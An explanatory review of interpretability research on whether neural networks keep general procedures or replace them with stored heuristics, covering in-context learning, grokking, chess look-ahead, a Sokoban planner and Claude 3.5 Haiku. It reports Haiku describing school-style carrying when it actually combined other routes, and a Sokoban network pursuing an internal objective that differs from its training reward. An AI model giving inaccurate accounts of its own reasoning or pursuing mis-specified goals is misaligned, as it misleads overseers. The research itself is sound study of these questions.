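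The switch happened almost entirely in the first layer. At first, this layer attached information about each image to the label that followed it, so the second layer could find and copy the label whose image matched the new one. Later, the first layer processed each label by itself, and the second layer looked for the label that had been paired with the new image's character during training. The second layer's role hardly changed. When the researchers put its final weights into copies of the network saved earlier in training, the copies behaved almost as before, except for those from the very start of training.

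By the strict definition, training compiled away the general procedure here, since the network once had it and then lost it. But much of the circuitry behind the procedure survived in a new role. Attention heads like those in the second layer are a well-known sign of in-context learning, so a researcher who found them in the finished network could easily mistake it for one that still learned from examples.

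The shared layer also helps explain why the general procedure appeared at all. When Singh and colleagues reassigned the labels for every input, so that memorization was useless, a new network made little progress for a long time. It learned quickly when it started with the second layer from the earlier network. Second layers from a network trained only on data where copying from a match could not work also helped, but only if they were taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into that network's training. With layers taken after the hybrid method had fully formed, copying from a match never emerged. The researchers call this relationship "coopetition" because the two methods compete for the first layer but help each other through the second.

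They summarized this in a small mathematical model. In simplified notation, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=(\ell_{\text{copy}}+\mu)\,\ell_{\text{hybrid}}+\alpha c,$$

where $\ell_{\text{copy}}$ and $\ell_{\text{hybrid}}$ are the errors of the two methods, $c$ measures how far both occupy the first layer, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of that competition. If $\mu$ is positive, perfect copying still leaves some loss, and only a perfect hybrid can bring the loss to zero. Copying forms first because it is faster to learn, and the hybrid later displaces it. If $\mu$ is zero, either method is enough, so the faster one stays.

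Based on the model, Singh and colleagues tried to preserve in-context learning by removing its small disadvantage. They made the matching image identical to the one the network had to label, instead of a different drawing of the same character. In-context learning then persisted, even though the network could still have memorized the labels. It also showed no sign of declining in the larger 12-layer network from 2023, but this result is less conclusive because that network loses the ability so slowly. The general procedure had therefore faded because it was slightly worse at the task.

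### How many tasks are enough

Chan and colleagues had already found that the training data determine which kind of learning develops. In-context learning was stronger when the data were "bursty", with the same character appearing several times in one input, and when a character's label could vary between inputs. It also strengthened as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600 and then to 12,800. All of these changes make stored answers harder to learn or less useful. *An all-transistor physical-learning transformer can be trained to perform in-context learning* (2026) reports the same transition in a one-layer transformer made of transistor circuits, where 10 classes encouraged memorization and 100 encouraged in-context learning. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) describes training with a new set of classes for every input, about 410 million sets in all, which is too many for a network to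 memorize.

In these experiments, networks usually developed one kind of learning at the expense of the other. Chan and colleagues found an exception when some characters were much more common than others. They made the frequency of the $k$th most common character proportional to $1/k^a$, a Zipf distribution. With 1,600 characters and $a=1$, the ten most common would account for about 37% of the data, while the rarest would appear about once in 12,700 draws. With this distribution, which is about as skewed as that of many natural languages, networks answered from memory for the ten most common characters and still used the context for new ones.

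This resembles the case in which search survives but the network uses it less often, though that state may not last. In longer runs by Singh and colleagues, the same skew greatly delayed the peak of in-context learning and made its decline gentler, but did not prevent the decline. With $a=2$, in-context learning never appeared. Singh and colleagues suggested that the large vocabulary and skew of natural language might explain why nobody had yet reported the same decline in large language models.

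A cleaner measurement of diversity comes from Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Here each task is a linear rule, and the network has to infer it from noisy examples. Suppose a rule is just a slope, training used only the slopes 1 and 3, and a new input contains the points $(1,\,2.2)$, $(1,\,2.2)$ and $(2,\,4.4)$. A network that treats 1 and 3 as the only possibilities will answer 3, since that slope fits much better than 1. Ridge regression, a standard method that allows any slope but slightly favours small ones, gives

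$$\hat{w}=\frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2+\sigma^2}=\frac{13.2}{6+0.25}\approx 2.11,$$

where the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is 0.25. This is much closer to the slope of 2.2 that the points suggest.

In the experiments, each rule consisted of eight numbers, and an input contained up to 16 examples. When training included only a limited set of rules, the best strategy on the training data was to assume that no others existed. An eight-layer transformer did this with up to about 64 rules. With more, it behaved increasingly like ridge regression and could handle rules it had never seen, though this made it slightly worse on the training rules than it could have been.

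Raventós and colleagues found a second threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ rules, or roughly 16,000 to 33,000. More training on the same rules moved the network towards memorization below this threshold and towards ridge regression above it. A smaller network had a threshold of about $2^{11.5}$, or 2,900. Weight decay, which continually shrinks the parameters, lowered the threshold significantly, while extra layers or width raised it. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) derives a related transition for a single layer of linear attention, which memorizes when training data are scarce and generalizes when they are plentiful.

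These thresholds point in the same direction as the formula from Hubinger and colleagues, in which greater variety favours computation at run time. But they apply to linear rules of eight numbers and to particular network sizes, so nobody can use them to predict how many kinds of maze would preserve a search procedure.

### Loss against complexity

Whether there is a permanent threshold is still in dispute. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, compared two idealized strategies across three kinds of task, including linear regression. One strategy assumes that only the training tasks exist, and the other allows for every task of the same kind. The memorizing strategy almost always has a lower loss on the training data, but it is more complex because it has to store every task. In a slightly simplified form, their formula for the log odds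 that a network prefers memorization is

$$\eta=\gamma\, t^{\,1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D)-\Delta K(D).$$

Here $t$ is the amount of training and $D$ the number of tasks. $\Delta L$ is memorization's advantage in loss, and $\Delta K$ is the penalty for its extra complexity. The constants $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ set how quickly evidence from training accumulates. Early in training the complexity term dominates, so the network generalizes. The loss term grows with training and eventually overtakes it, at

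$$t^*=\left[\frac{\Delta K(D)}{\gamma\,\Delta L(D)}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}.$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.5, for example, the exponent is 2. If adding tasks doubles the complexity penalty, the switch to memorization takes four times as long. If it also halves memorization's advantage in loss, the switch takes 16 times as long. This is why the time grows faster than the number of tasks. With enough tasks, the two strategies give nearly the same answers, and the switch might never happen in practice.

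Wurgaft and colleagues predicted the outputs of transformers throughout training with high accuracy by fitting only three constants in each setting. They disagree with Raventós and colleagues about what happens above the threshold, since their own networks kept drifting slowly towards memorization even with many tasks. If they are right, greater diversity may only postpone the loss of a general procedure, though possibly for longer than anyone would train a model.

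Complexity in this account means description length, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimated from the size of the compressed code and data that each strategy needs. This measure does not include how long a strategy takes to run. In this account, therefore, a bias toward simplicity delays memorization, and pressure to reduce loss eventually produces it.

Larger networks memorized more. Wurgaft and colleagues found that widening the feed-forward layers weakened the complexity penalty, which is consistent with the higher thresholds Raventós and colleagues found in larger models. This gives some support to Shah's expectation that extra capacity would make networks replace general procedures with heuristics. But in 2023, Singh and colleagues found that wider networks kept in-context learning longer, so the effect of size depends on the task and which part of the network grows.

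### Generalization as unfinished memorization

The two strategies may be less separate than they appear. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) studied the same linear regression task using models with fixed internal features, so training could change only the weight each feature received. These models can't build new circuits, but they still generalized first and memorized later.

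Turnbull and Simon explain this by writing the memorizing solution as a sum of terms, from simple to complicated. The models learn the simple terms first:

1. They predict from the average of the training rules and ignore the examples.
2. They learn a term that estimates the rule from the examples in the input. This comes close to ridge regression, so the model can now solve new rules.
3. They learn more complicated terms, which pull each estimate towards the nearest rule from training.

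On this account, the general procedure is an early form of the memorizing one. The model fits the training data better at every stage, and its ability to handle new rules is a by-product of the second stage.

The complicated terms depend on the statistical pattern of the training rules, so the arrangement of the rules matters more than their number. In three dimensions, Turnbull and Simon chose four rules that averaged to zero and varied equally in every direction. A fixed-feature model trained on them learned to solve new rules almost perfectly and did not memorize the four even after a billion examples. They also trained 12-layer transformers on 256 rules. When they arranged the rules to remove kurtosis, a statistic that reflects how often extreme values occur, the network kept generalizing throughout training. Removing only part of the kurtosis delayed memorization.

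This is another reason the number of tasks is a poor measure of diversity. It also means a general ability can fade without one mechanism displacing another. Singh and colleagues did find a mechanism changing roles, but their network learned labels for characters. Turnbull and Simon restrict their theory to linear regression, and nobody has shown that a search procedure could arise as a half-learned table of answers.

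### When efficiency means small weights

Networks can also move in the opposite direction, from stored answers to a general procedure. The standard example is addition on a clock face with 113 hours, where $100+20$ gives 7 and there are 12,769 possible sums. A small transformer trained on some of these sums first memorizes them and fails on the rest. Much later in training, it begins to answer the rest correctly too, a change researchers call grokking. By then the network has learned a general method that represents numbers as rotations and combines their angles.

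Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute this to weight decay. (Shah is the same researcher who debated lookup tables with Hubinger.) Their training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}+\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where the first term measures errors in prediction, $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the overall size of the parameters and $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty. They call a circuit efficient if it can produce confident answers with small parameters. When two circuits both answer the training examples correctly, training can lower the loss by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

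A memorizing circuit needs larger parameters for each example it stores, but the general circuit does not. In an invented case where each stored sum adds 1 unit to $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ and the general circuit takes up 1,000 units in total, memorization is more efficient below 1,000 training examples and the general circuit is more efficient above. That threshold is the critical dataset size. Doubling $\alpha$ doubles the penalty on both circuits, so the critical size stays the same.

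This led Varma and colleagues to predict that a network could lose a general method if they removed some of its training data. They trained networks on all the sums until every answer was correct, then continued training on a small subset. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other sums fell almost to zero but stayed perfect on the subset. As predicted, the strength of weight decay made almost no difference to the final accuracy. They called the loss of the general method "ungrokking" and observed it on many other arithmetic and algebraic tasks.

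This is the opposite of Logan's result with people. Narrow practice removed the networks' general method even though it contained nothing new for them to learn.

Near the critical size, some networks ended with a mixture of both circuits. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from scratch on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, and at least six settled at intermediate accuracy, including one that answered 83% of the unseen sums correctly. The critical size also depended on a network's history. One network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 sums to reach 70% accuracy, but networks that already had the general method stayed at that level with only 800 to 1,000. A general procedure can therefore survive on data that would not have produced it, much as learning persisted in the simulated foragers once it had evolved.

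Varma and colleagues acknowledge that grokking sometimes happens without weight decay, though more slowly, so their explanation is incomplete. They also expect realistic tasks to involve many circuits instead of two clearly separate groups. In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024), larger models needed fewer examples to generalize, whereas Raventós and colleagues found that larger models trained on linear regression needed more tasks.

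### The direction depends on the penalty

"Efficient" means different things in these results and in the original compiling argument, so they disagree about which solutions efficiency favors. Varma and colleagues call a network efficient when its parameters are small, which favors a general method because it can replace many stored answers. In the compiling argument, efficiency means doing little work at run time, which favors stored answers over a general method.

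| Penalty on | With few cases to store | With many cases to store | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of parameters | Stored answers | General procedure | Experiments by Varma and colleagues |
| Description length | Stored answers | General procedure | Formula that Wurgaft and colleagues fitted to trained networks |
| Running time | Stored answers | Stored answers, if they fit | Theory only |

Only the first row describes a penalty that the researchers deliberately added to training. It includes the weight-decay experiments of Raventós and colleagues and the regularized runs in the 2023 paper by Singh and colleagues, and the penalty helped the general procedure in both. Varma and colleagues proposed that the regularized runs have the same explanation as grokking, since copying from context is a general method and the dataset was large.

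The cases in which in-context learning faded support one part of the compiling argument. They show that long training alone can lead gradient descent to build a general procedure and later replace it with stored knowledge that works on the same data. They don't support the claim that pressure to compute less causes the replacement, because no network in these experiments was under such pressure.

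A search procedure might also hold up less well under weight decay than copying did. In the regularized runs, the network could copy from a match on every training input, which kept reinforcing the copying circuit. A search circuit that the network needs only in rare cases would get much less reinforcement.

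## Search and heuristics inside game-playing networks

Playing a game involves choosing between actions, unlike copying a label from an example. Programmers also know good search algorithms for many games, so researchers have some idea of what search would look like inside a network that plays well.

In *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, Hobbhahn and Peigné predicted that networks trained to play chess, solve mazes or solve small optimization problems would learn stacks of heuristics that borrow some aspects of search, rather than rediscover the iterative algorithms people use for these tasks. They expected the same of general-purpose language models, and predicted that a model like GPT-3 would use different circuits to suggest moves in chess and Go, even though a single tree search could handle both.

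One of their examples is the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can hold. A standard method considers one item at a time. Let $V_i(c)$ be the highest value that the first $i$ items can provide in a bag that holds weight $c$. If item $i$ has weight $w_i$ and value $v_i$, and fits in the bag, then

$$V_i(c)=\max\big(V_{i-1}(c),\ V_{i-1}(c-w_i)+v_i\big).$$

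Each step of the standard method compares leaving an item out with packing it. A feed-forward network, in which information passes through each layer once, would need a separate copy of this step in layer after layer. Hobbhahn and Peigné thought heuristics would make better use of the space, even if they failed in some unusual cases. One commenter on their post disagreed and expected a network with more layers than the largest weight to learn the standard method. An author replied that seeing this happen would change their view considerably. Hobbhahn and Peigné also wrote that their arguments would need rethinking for networks with more recurrence.

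### Strong play without outside search

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a hand-coded tree search. Without the search, the raw network chooses a move in one forward pass. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* gives the raw network a rating of 3,055 and places it above the best human players. DeepMind's 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero gives the same rating, but the comparison with people seems too generous. On the same scale, DeepMind rated the earlier version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui at 3,144, and the one that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, at 3,739.

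The full AlphaGo Zero system reached 5,185. Under the Elo rating system, a player's expected score against an opponent rated $d$ points higher is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{d/400}}.$$

With a gap of 2,130 Elo points, the raw network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full system, so whatever it does internally is a poor substitute for the external search. This fits Hubinger's guess that AlphaZero was strong but not superhuman without its tree search.

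Chess networks also play well in a single pass. Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer to predict how Stockfish, a conventional chess engine that uses search, would evaluate positions and moves (*Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, 2024). Jenner, Kapur and colleagues describe such networks as arguably approaching grandmaster level (*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, 2024).

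Strong play alone cannot show whether a network searches internally. A network could find a knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once, by working out where the knight would land and what it would attack next, or by recognizing the arrangement of pieces from thousands of earlier examples. Both methods produce the same move. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked whether a network that imitated a planning algorithm almost perfectly should count as planning, and they chose to judge by behaviour. Because behaviour cannot settle whether training has replaced search with heuristics, later researchers looked inside the networks.

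### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine similar to AlphaZero. Jenner and colleagues studied its policy network, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, without the engine's tree search. On its own, the network has a rating of over 2,600 on the chess site Lichess. Its developers trained it to match the results of tree searches by an earlier model, which is a very direct form of amortization.

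To find positions in which simple heuristics were likely to fail, the researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the ones that the full Leela network could solve but a smaller version could not, which left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to a square where Black must take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate with a rook. The knight move makes sense only because of the checkmate, which is the third move when each player's moves are counted separately.

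Jenner and colleagues tested whether the network used information about the third move. The network stores separate internal values for each of the 64 squares, so they ran it on a puzzle and on a slightly altered position, then copied the values for one square from the altered run into the original. In the tenth layer, copying the values for the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower its probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from the first move's landing square and the altered square, the most important other square had an average effect of only 0.55.

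The researchers also found that one attention head often carried information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one number in that head to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5. Other heads connected squares according to how knights, bishops and rooks move. When the researchers stopped the relevant heads from carrying information about the third move's consequences, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested.

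Finally, the researchers trained a probe, a small model that reads information from another network's internal values, to predict where the third move would land. Its accuracy was 92% on Leela, but the same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random parameters, so the probe was not computing the move by itself.

Search requires comparing alternatives, so looking ahead along one sequence of moves is not enough. Jenner and colleagues did not test for this comparison, and they could not describe the exact algorithm. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) reports evidence that the network considers several sequences and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far ahead it looks depends strongly on the position.

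Look-ahead doesn't always determine the move either. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests on "forgotten" puzzles to find out whether look-ahead had failed or had worked normally and then been overridden. It concludes that learned preferences among moves can override look-ahead.

These findings fit Hobbhahn and Peigné's expectation that networks would mix heuristics with search-like parts. They also show that training a network to predict the results of a search can produce look-ahead inside the network. But they provide little evidence about how often the network uses look-ahead, because the researchers selected difficult puzzles, and only 2.5% of the original collection passed their filters.

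### How a network plans in Sokoban

The most detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The version that researchers usually study has an eight-by-eight playing area with four boxes and four targets.

Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network to play Sokoban by trial and error, without giving it a search algorithm or a model of the game. The network has three layers and runs them three times before each move, for nine layers of computation. It also keeps its internal values between moves, so it can continue a calculation from one move to the next. After a billion moves of training, it failed on about 1% of new levels. The next-best network, a large feed-forward one, failed about four times as often.

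The recurrent network also solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels when the researchers made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start. The board did not change during those steps, so a rule that only maps positions to moves would have gained nothing from them. The improvement suggested that the network was building a plan gradually.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found the network's plan by training simple probes to predict, for every square, whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. Plotted on the board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and these became more accurate with extra steps. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target. The network sometimes abandoned an obvious route that was blocked in favour of a longer one.

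The plans affected what the network did. In levels with a short and a long route, the researchers changed the network's internal values to mark the short route as unused and the long one as planned. When the routes were for the player, it took the long one in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. When they were for a box, the change worked in 56% to 81% of cases. Random changes of similar size worked much less often.

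In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then worked out much of the algorithm from the network's weights. The network has 96 channels, 32 in each of its three layers, and each channel is a grid with one number for every square. In a "push right" channel, a high number on a square means the network plans to push a box right from there. Of the 96 channels, 59 store parts of the plan. When the researchers erased what these channels had retained from earlier steps, the network's success rate fell by about 58%. Doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by about 11%.

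A plan develops roughly as follows:

1. The network marks the beginnings of possible routes beside boxes and targets.
2. It extends each route by one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. The same small set of weights does this everywhere on the board. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a route usually turns only when something is in the way.
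3. If a route hits a wall, negative values appear there. The weights that extend routes also carry these values back along the route and erase it, which lets another route grow from an earlier turning.
4. If several routes lead away from a box, each one weakens the others until only the strongest is left.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested these steps by interfering with them. When they made the negative values at a wall positive, the network kept the blocked route and planned to push a box through the wall. When they removed the connections that make routes compete, two equally good routes both stayed active. Some channels hold moves for roughly the next ten steps and others hold moves up to 50 steps away, so the network can plan two pushes in different directions from the same square.

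Contrary to the prediction about mazes, the network applies the same procedure repeatedly. But it is recurrent, the case that Hobbhahn and Peigné set aside. Its preference for straight routes is a heuristic, so the algorithm combines heuristics with search, even though its main steps are fairly orderly.

### Whether the Sokoban planner is a mesa-optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimizers that choose actions exist. In their ICLR 2026 slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, they call the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer". They argue that it has the main parts of a search algorithm: a representation of states, a way to predict the results of moves, a rule for which routes to extend, and a measure for choosing among them.

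That measure differs from the training reward. The network earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 point for each box it put on a target. It lost 0.1 points on every move, whereas Guez and colleagues had used a penalty of only 0.01. The strength of a route does not reflect this penalty. The network usually picks short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the first complete route tends to suppress the rest.

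The researchers confirmed this with a box that had two routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When they set the network's internal values so that each route was two squares from completion, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter. In ordinary levels, choosing the route that connects first works almost as well as choosing the shortest. This is a harmless example of the mismatch in objectives that worried Hubinger and colleagues.

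In a revised version of the team's earlier paper, *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave concluded with low confidence that the network does not carry out an explicit search. The disagreement with the team's later work is partly about definitions. The network compares only a few routes at a time, so Vendrov would probably not consider it very search-like. It can plan for almost any arrangement of walls, boxes and targets, which gives it some of the flexibility that Wentworth requires. But nobody has shown that it can pursue a goal other than putting boxes on targets.

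Taufeeque and colleagues also could not explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, although the order of pushes often determines whether a level can be solved. Small changes that should be irrelevant, such as moving the player by one square, can change the plan. The evidence that the network searches is therefore strong for individual routes but weaker for whole solutions. By Hubinger and colleagues' definition, the network seems to be a narrow mesa-optimizer whose objective concerns only the puzzle.

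### What extra time adds

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues trained the same kind of network for two billion moves and measured the effect of extra time more closely. With six free steps at the start, its success rate on medium levels rose from 76.6% to 81.3%. More than six steps did not help. The rise was a net gain, since the network solved 6.9% of levels only with the extra steps and 2.2% only without them.

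Extra computation steps made the network less greedy. In levels it solved only with those steps, it took longer to place the first three boxes but placed the fourth sooner. Without them, it often pushed the nearest box onto a target before it had a full plan, which could block the other boxes.

The network also learned to gain time by itself. It sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every move reduced its reward. Several findings suggest that most of these circles served a purpose:

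- Most of them began within the first five moves of a level, when a mistake could still ruin everything. Six free steps at the start removed about 75% of these early circles.
- When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of steps standing still, the network then made exactly the same moves for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.
- On hard levels, plans were worse than usual when a circle began and improved about 60% faster per step while it lasted.
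- When the researchers retrained the network with an option to stand still at a lower charge, it replaced many of the circles with standing still.

The penalty per move does not discourage computation within a move, because the network runs all nine layers regardless. But a network that needs more computation has to make extra moves to get it. Training also discounted rewards by 3% for each step of delay, so a 10-point reward for finishing a level at step 30 is worth about 4.0 points at the start. Walking in circles for six steps reduces this to about 3.3, and each extra move also incurs the penalty. Training therefore discourages waiting when the network would have solved the level anyway, but can strongly reward it when the plan is not ready and the network would otherwise have blocked a box.

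This efficiency pressure did not eliminate planning. The benefit of free steps appeared within the first 70 million moves and grew slightly until about 200 million, then levelled off on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that the network developed better heuristics for medium levels and also became better at recognizing when to walk in circles. If it was already taking the time it needed by walking in circles, free steps would add less.

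The gain from extra time may have declined partly because the network had fewer failures left to fix. Its success rate on medium levels rose from 47.9% after 100 million moves to 76.6% after two billion, so its failures fell by more than half. Even if extra time had continued to fix the same share of failures, the gain in percentage points would have shrunk.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this more directly by examining copies of the network saved throughout training. The connections that make routes compete had reached their final pattern after 19 million moves, less than 1% of the total, and grew stronger over the rest of training. If heuristics had gradually replaced this part of the search, the connections might have weakened or lost their pattern. The researchers tracked only one mechanism in detail, but the result is hard to reconcile with training compiling the planner away. The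 network may still have used its planner less in easy levels, as the decline on medium levels would suggest.

### Local rules in Othello

A network trained on the board game Othello gives a different result. In Othello, players take turns placing discs and flip any line of the opponent's discs that they trap between two of their own. Researchers trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from random games to predict legal next moves. They found that it had learned to keep track of the discs, even though it was never shown the board.

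*OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024) reports that the network works out who owns each disc using many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. One rule might be that if a player has played on a certain square and a neighbouring square is still empty, the discs in a particular line belong to the opponent. A person would write one short procedure for every move, which looks in all eight directions from the new disc and flips any discs it has trapped.

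This supports the prediction that a network may learn many heuristics even when a compact general procedure exists. The network's shallow depth probably contributed. A full game has about 60 moves, so a network with eight layers could not update the board one move at a time within a forward pass. Rules that apply to many moves at once need far fewer layers.

The Othello games were random, and the network only had to identify legal moves, so planning ahead would not have improved its score. The result therefore does not show that training removes search. Nor has anyone shown that the network ever contained a general procedure for updating the board that its learned rules later replaced.

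### Recurrence, depth and variety

| Network | Reuses the same layers? | Layers per move | Training data | What researchers found inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT | No | 8 | Random legal games | Many local rules for tracking discs |
| Leela's policy network | No | 15 | Chess positions with results from tree search | Look-ahead in difficult positions |
| Sokoban network | Yes, and it keeps its internal values between moves | 9 | 900,000 puzzle levels | A repeated procedure that extends, rejects and selects routes |

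The clearest search procedure is in the recurrent network, which can reuse its weights. This fits the caveat in *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, but the three tasks also differ, so the table cannot isolate the effect of recurrence. Look-ahead can form without recurrence, as it did in Leela. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a feed-forward network that plays Sokoban.

Comparisons on Sokoban help separate the effects of recurrence and depth. Guez and colleagues found that a single layer repeated nine times did worse than three layers repeated three times. A network with nine different layers, run once per move, learned more slowly at first than the three-layer network but eventually solved more medium levels (94% against 91.5%). The nine-layer network still carried information from one move to the next. A network seems to need both enough distinct layers to represent the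 problem and some way to continue a calculation.

Recurrence did not give the network a special advantage on hard levels. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues report that the recurrent network solved 42.8% of them, while a feed-forward network with more than twice as many parameters solved 26.2%. But when they compared versions of the two networks, saved at different points in training, that did equally well on ordinary levels, the two also did about equally well on harder ones. If only the recurrent network had been searching, one might have expected it to do better on the harder levels.

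Learned planning can replace much of an outside search and take far less time. Guez and colleagues compared their nine-layer network with a tree search that used a smaller network to suggest moves. Their network solved 80% of the hardest levels in less than 48 minutes, while the tree search solved 94% but took 10 hours. Training had amortized much of the search, but the network still benefited from more time.

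The effect of variety in the training levels is less clear. The formula of Hubinger and colleagues suggests that a network trained on few levels would rely on stored answers. Guez and colleagues trained networks on 1,000, 10,000 or 900,000 levels. Those trained on only 1,000 did worse even on the levels they had practised, apparently because a small set had fewer easy levels to prepare them for harder ones. With 10,000 levels, the success rate on new levels was 6.5 percentage points lower than on practised ones for the three-layer network and 33.5 points lower for a one-layer network. The larger network therefore relied less on memorizing levels, contrary to what Shah's argument about extra capacity might suggest. But it also did more computation per move, and the researchers did not examine how either network chose its moves.

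They also did not test whether a network that already plans would lose that ability with further training on a few familiar levels. Varma and colleagues ran this kind of test on networks that had learned addition, and the networks lost the general method. A similar experiment in Sokoban would directly test whether repetition can compile away a planner.

The training levels limited how far the network could plan. On boards larger than those in training, the values that mark a route fade after about 10 to 15 squares. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this with zigzag corridors, which require long routes but little choice. The network solved them on boards up to 15 squares wide and failed on larger ones. A 20% increase in the weights that maintain and extend routes let the same network solve corridors on boards up to 25 squares wide. The network had learned a general way to extend a route, but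 training had made it strong enough only for the distances in the training levels. This failure is similar to Hubinger's example of a program that repeats a loop only as often as its training cases required.

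## Planning and rules of thumb inside language models

Two earlier arguments lead to opposite predictions about language models. The models' training text contains an enormous variety of problems, which should favour working out answers at run time. But each forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which should favour stored rules. Researchers examining the internals of trained models have found many stored rules and a limited kind of planning.

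### Arithmetic from many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that four language models neither work out problems such as 226 − 68 digit by digit nor recall memorised answers. They replaced the output of one component at a time with its output on a different problem, and measured how the answer changed. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copied the two numbers and the operator to the last position in the text, where feed-forward layers in the second half of the network produced the answer. When they held everything outside this circuit at its average value, the circuit still accounted for 96% of the model's performance, measured by how strongly it favoured the right answer.

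The arithmetic needed only about 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5%. One of them responds to subtraction problems whose answers lie between 150 and 180, and makes every number in that range more likely. Others respond to different features, such as the first number being even. Each rule has a small effect, and the model answers 158 because several rules make that number more likely at once. The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to rules of this kind. When they switched off all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the problems it covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. The other rules made up for part of the loss.

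The 91% figure depends on a list of rule types that the researchers drew up themselves. The models also process a number such as 226 as a single token, which makes digit-by-digit methods harder. Models that process each digit separately might work differently.

Nikankin and colleagues also examined copies of another model, Pythia-6.9B, saved between training step 23,000, when it first did arithmetic well, and step 143,000. In every copy, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero. If the model had first learned a general procedure and later replaced it with rules, the early copies should have kept some of their accuracy without the rules. Training therefore seems never to have built a general procedure for arithmetic that could be compiled away. This result may not apply to planning, because arithmetic doesn't require choosing between actions.

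Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar mixture of rules in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), they trained a more readable model to imitate Haiku's feed-forward layers. The readable model has 30 million components, called features, and many of them match a recognizable concept such as a word or a sound. The researchers traced which features influenced an answer, then tested the explanation by strengthening or suppressing those features in Haiku itself.

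Haiku uses two routes at the same time to add 36 and 59. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other uses a stored fact, that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, its reply described carrying the 1, the method taught in school.

The feature for this stored fact is also active outside explicit sums, when Haiku predicts times in a table of astronomical measurements or the year of a journal citation from its volume number. In one citation, the researchers replaced "6 plus 9" with "9 plus 9", and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. A heuristic can therefore be general-purpose, so finding that a model uses the same mechanism for many tasks is not enough to show that the model searches.

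### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues used the same method to study how Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected it to improvise the line and pick a rhyme at the end. Instead, they found the following steps:

1. At the end of the first line, features for the sound of "grab it" activate features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit".
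2. These features are active at the line break, before Haiku has written any of the second line.
3. The "rabbit" features make a comparison more likely, which leads to the word "like".
4. When Haiku reaches the end of the line, the same features make "rabbit" the likely last word.

Suppressing the "rabbit" features produced a line that ended in "habit" and had a different middle. The researchers could also insert a word that did not rhyme. In 25 random poems, they activated the features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. Haiku ended the line with the inserted word in 70% of cases, usually after writing a sentence that led up to it. In the carrot poem, they also tried other positions, but the intervention worked only at the line break.

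The 70% measures how often Haiku follows an inserted plan, not how often it plans on its own. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed such features in the rest, or Haiku may not always plan. They report that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published examples from these successes. The imitation model is also imperfect and does not explain why attention heads attend to particular words.

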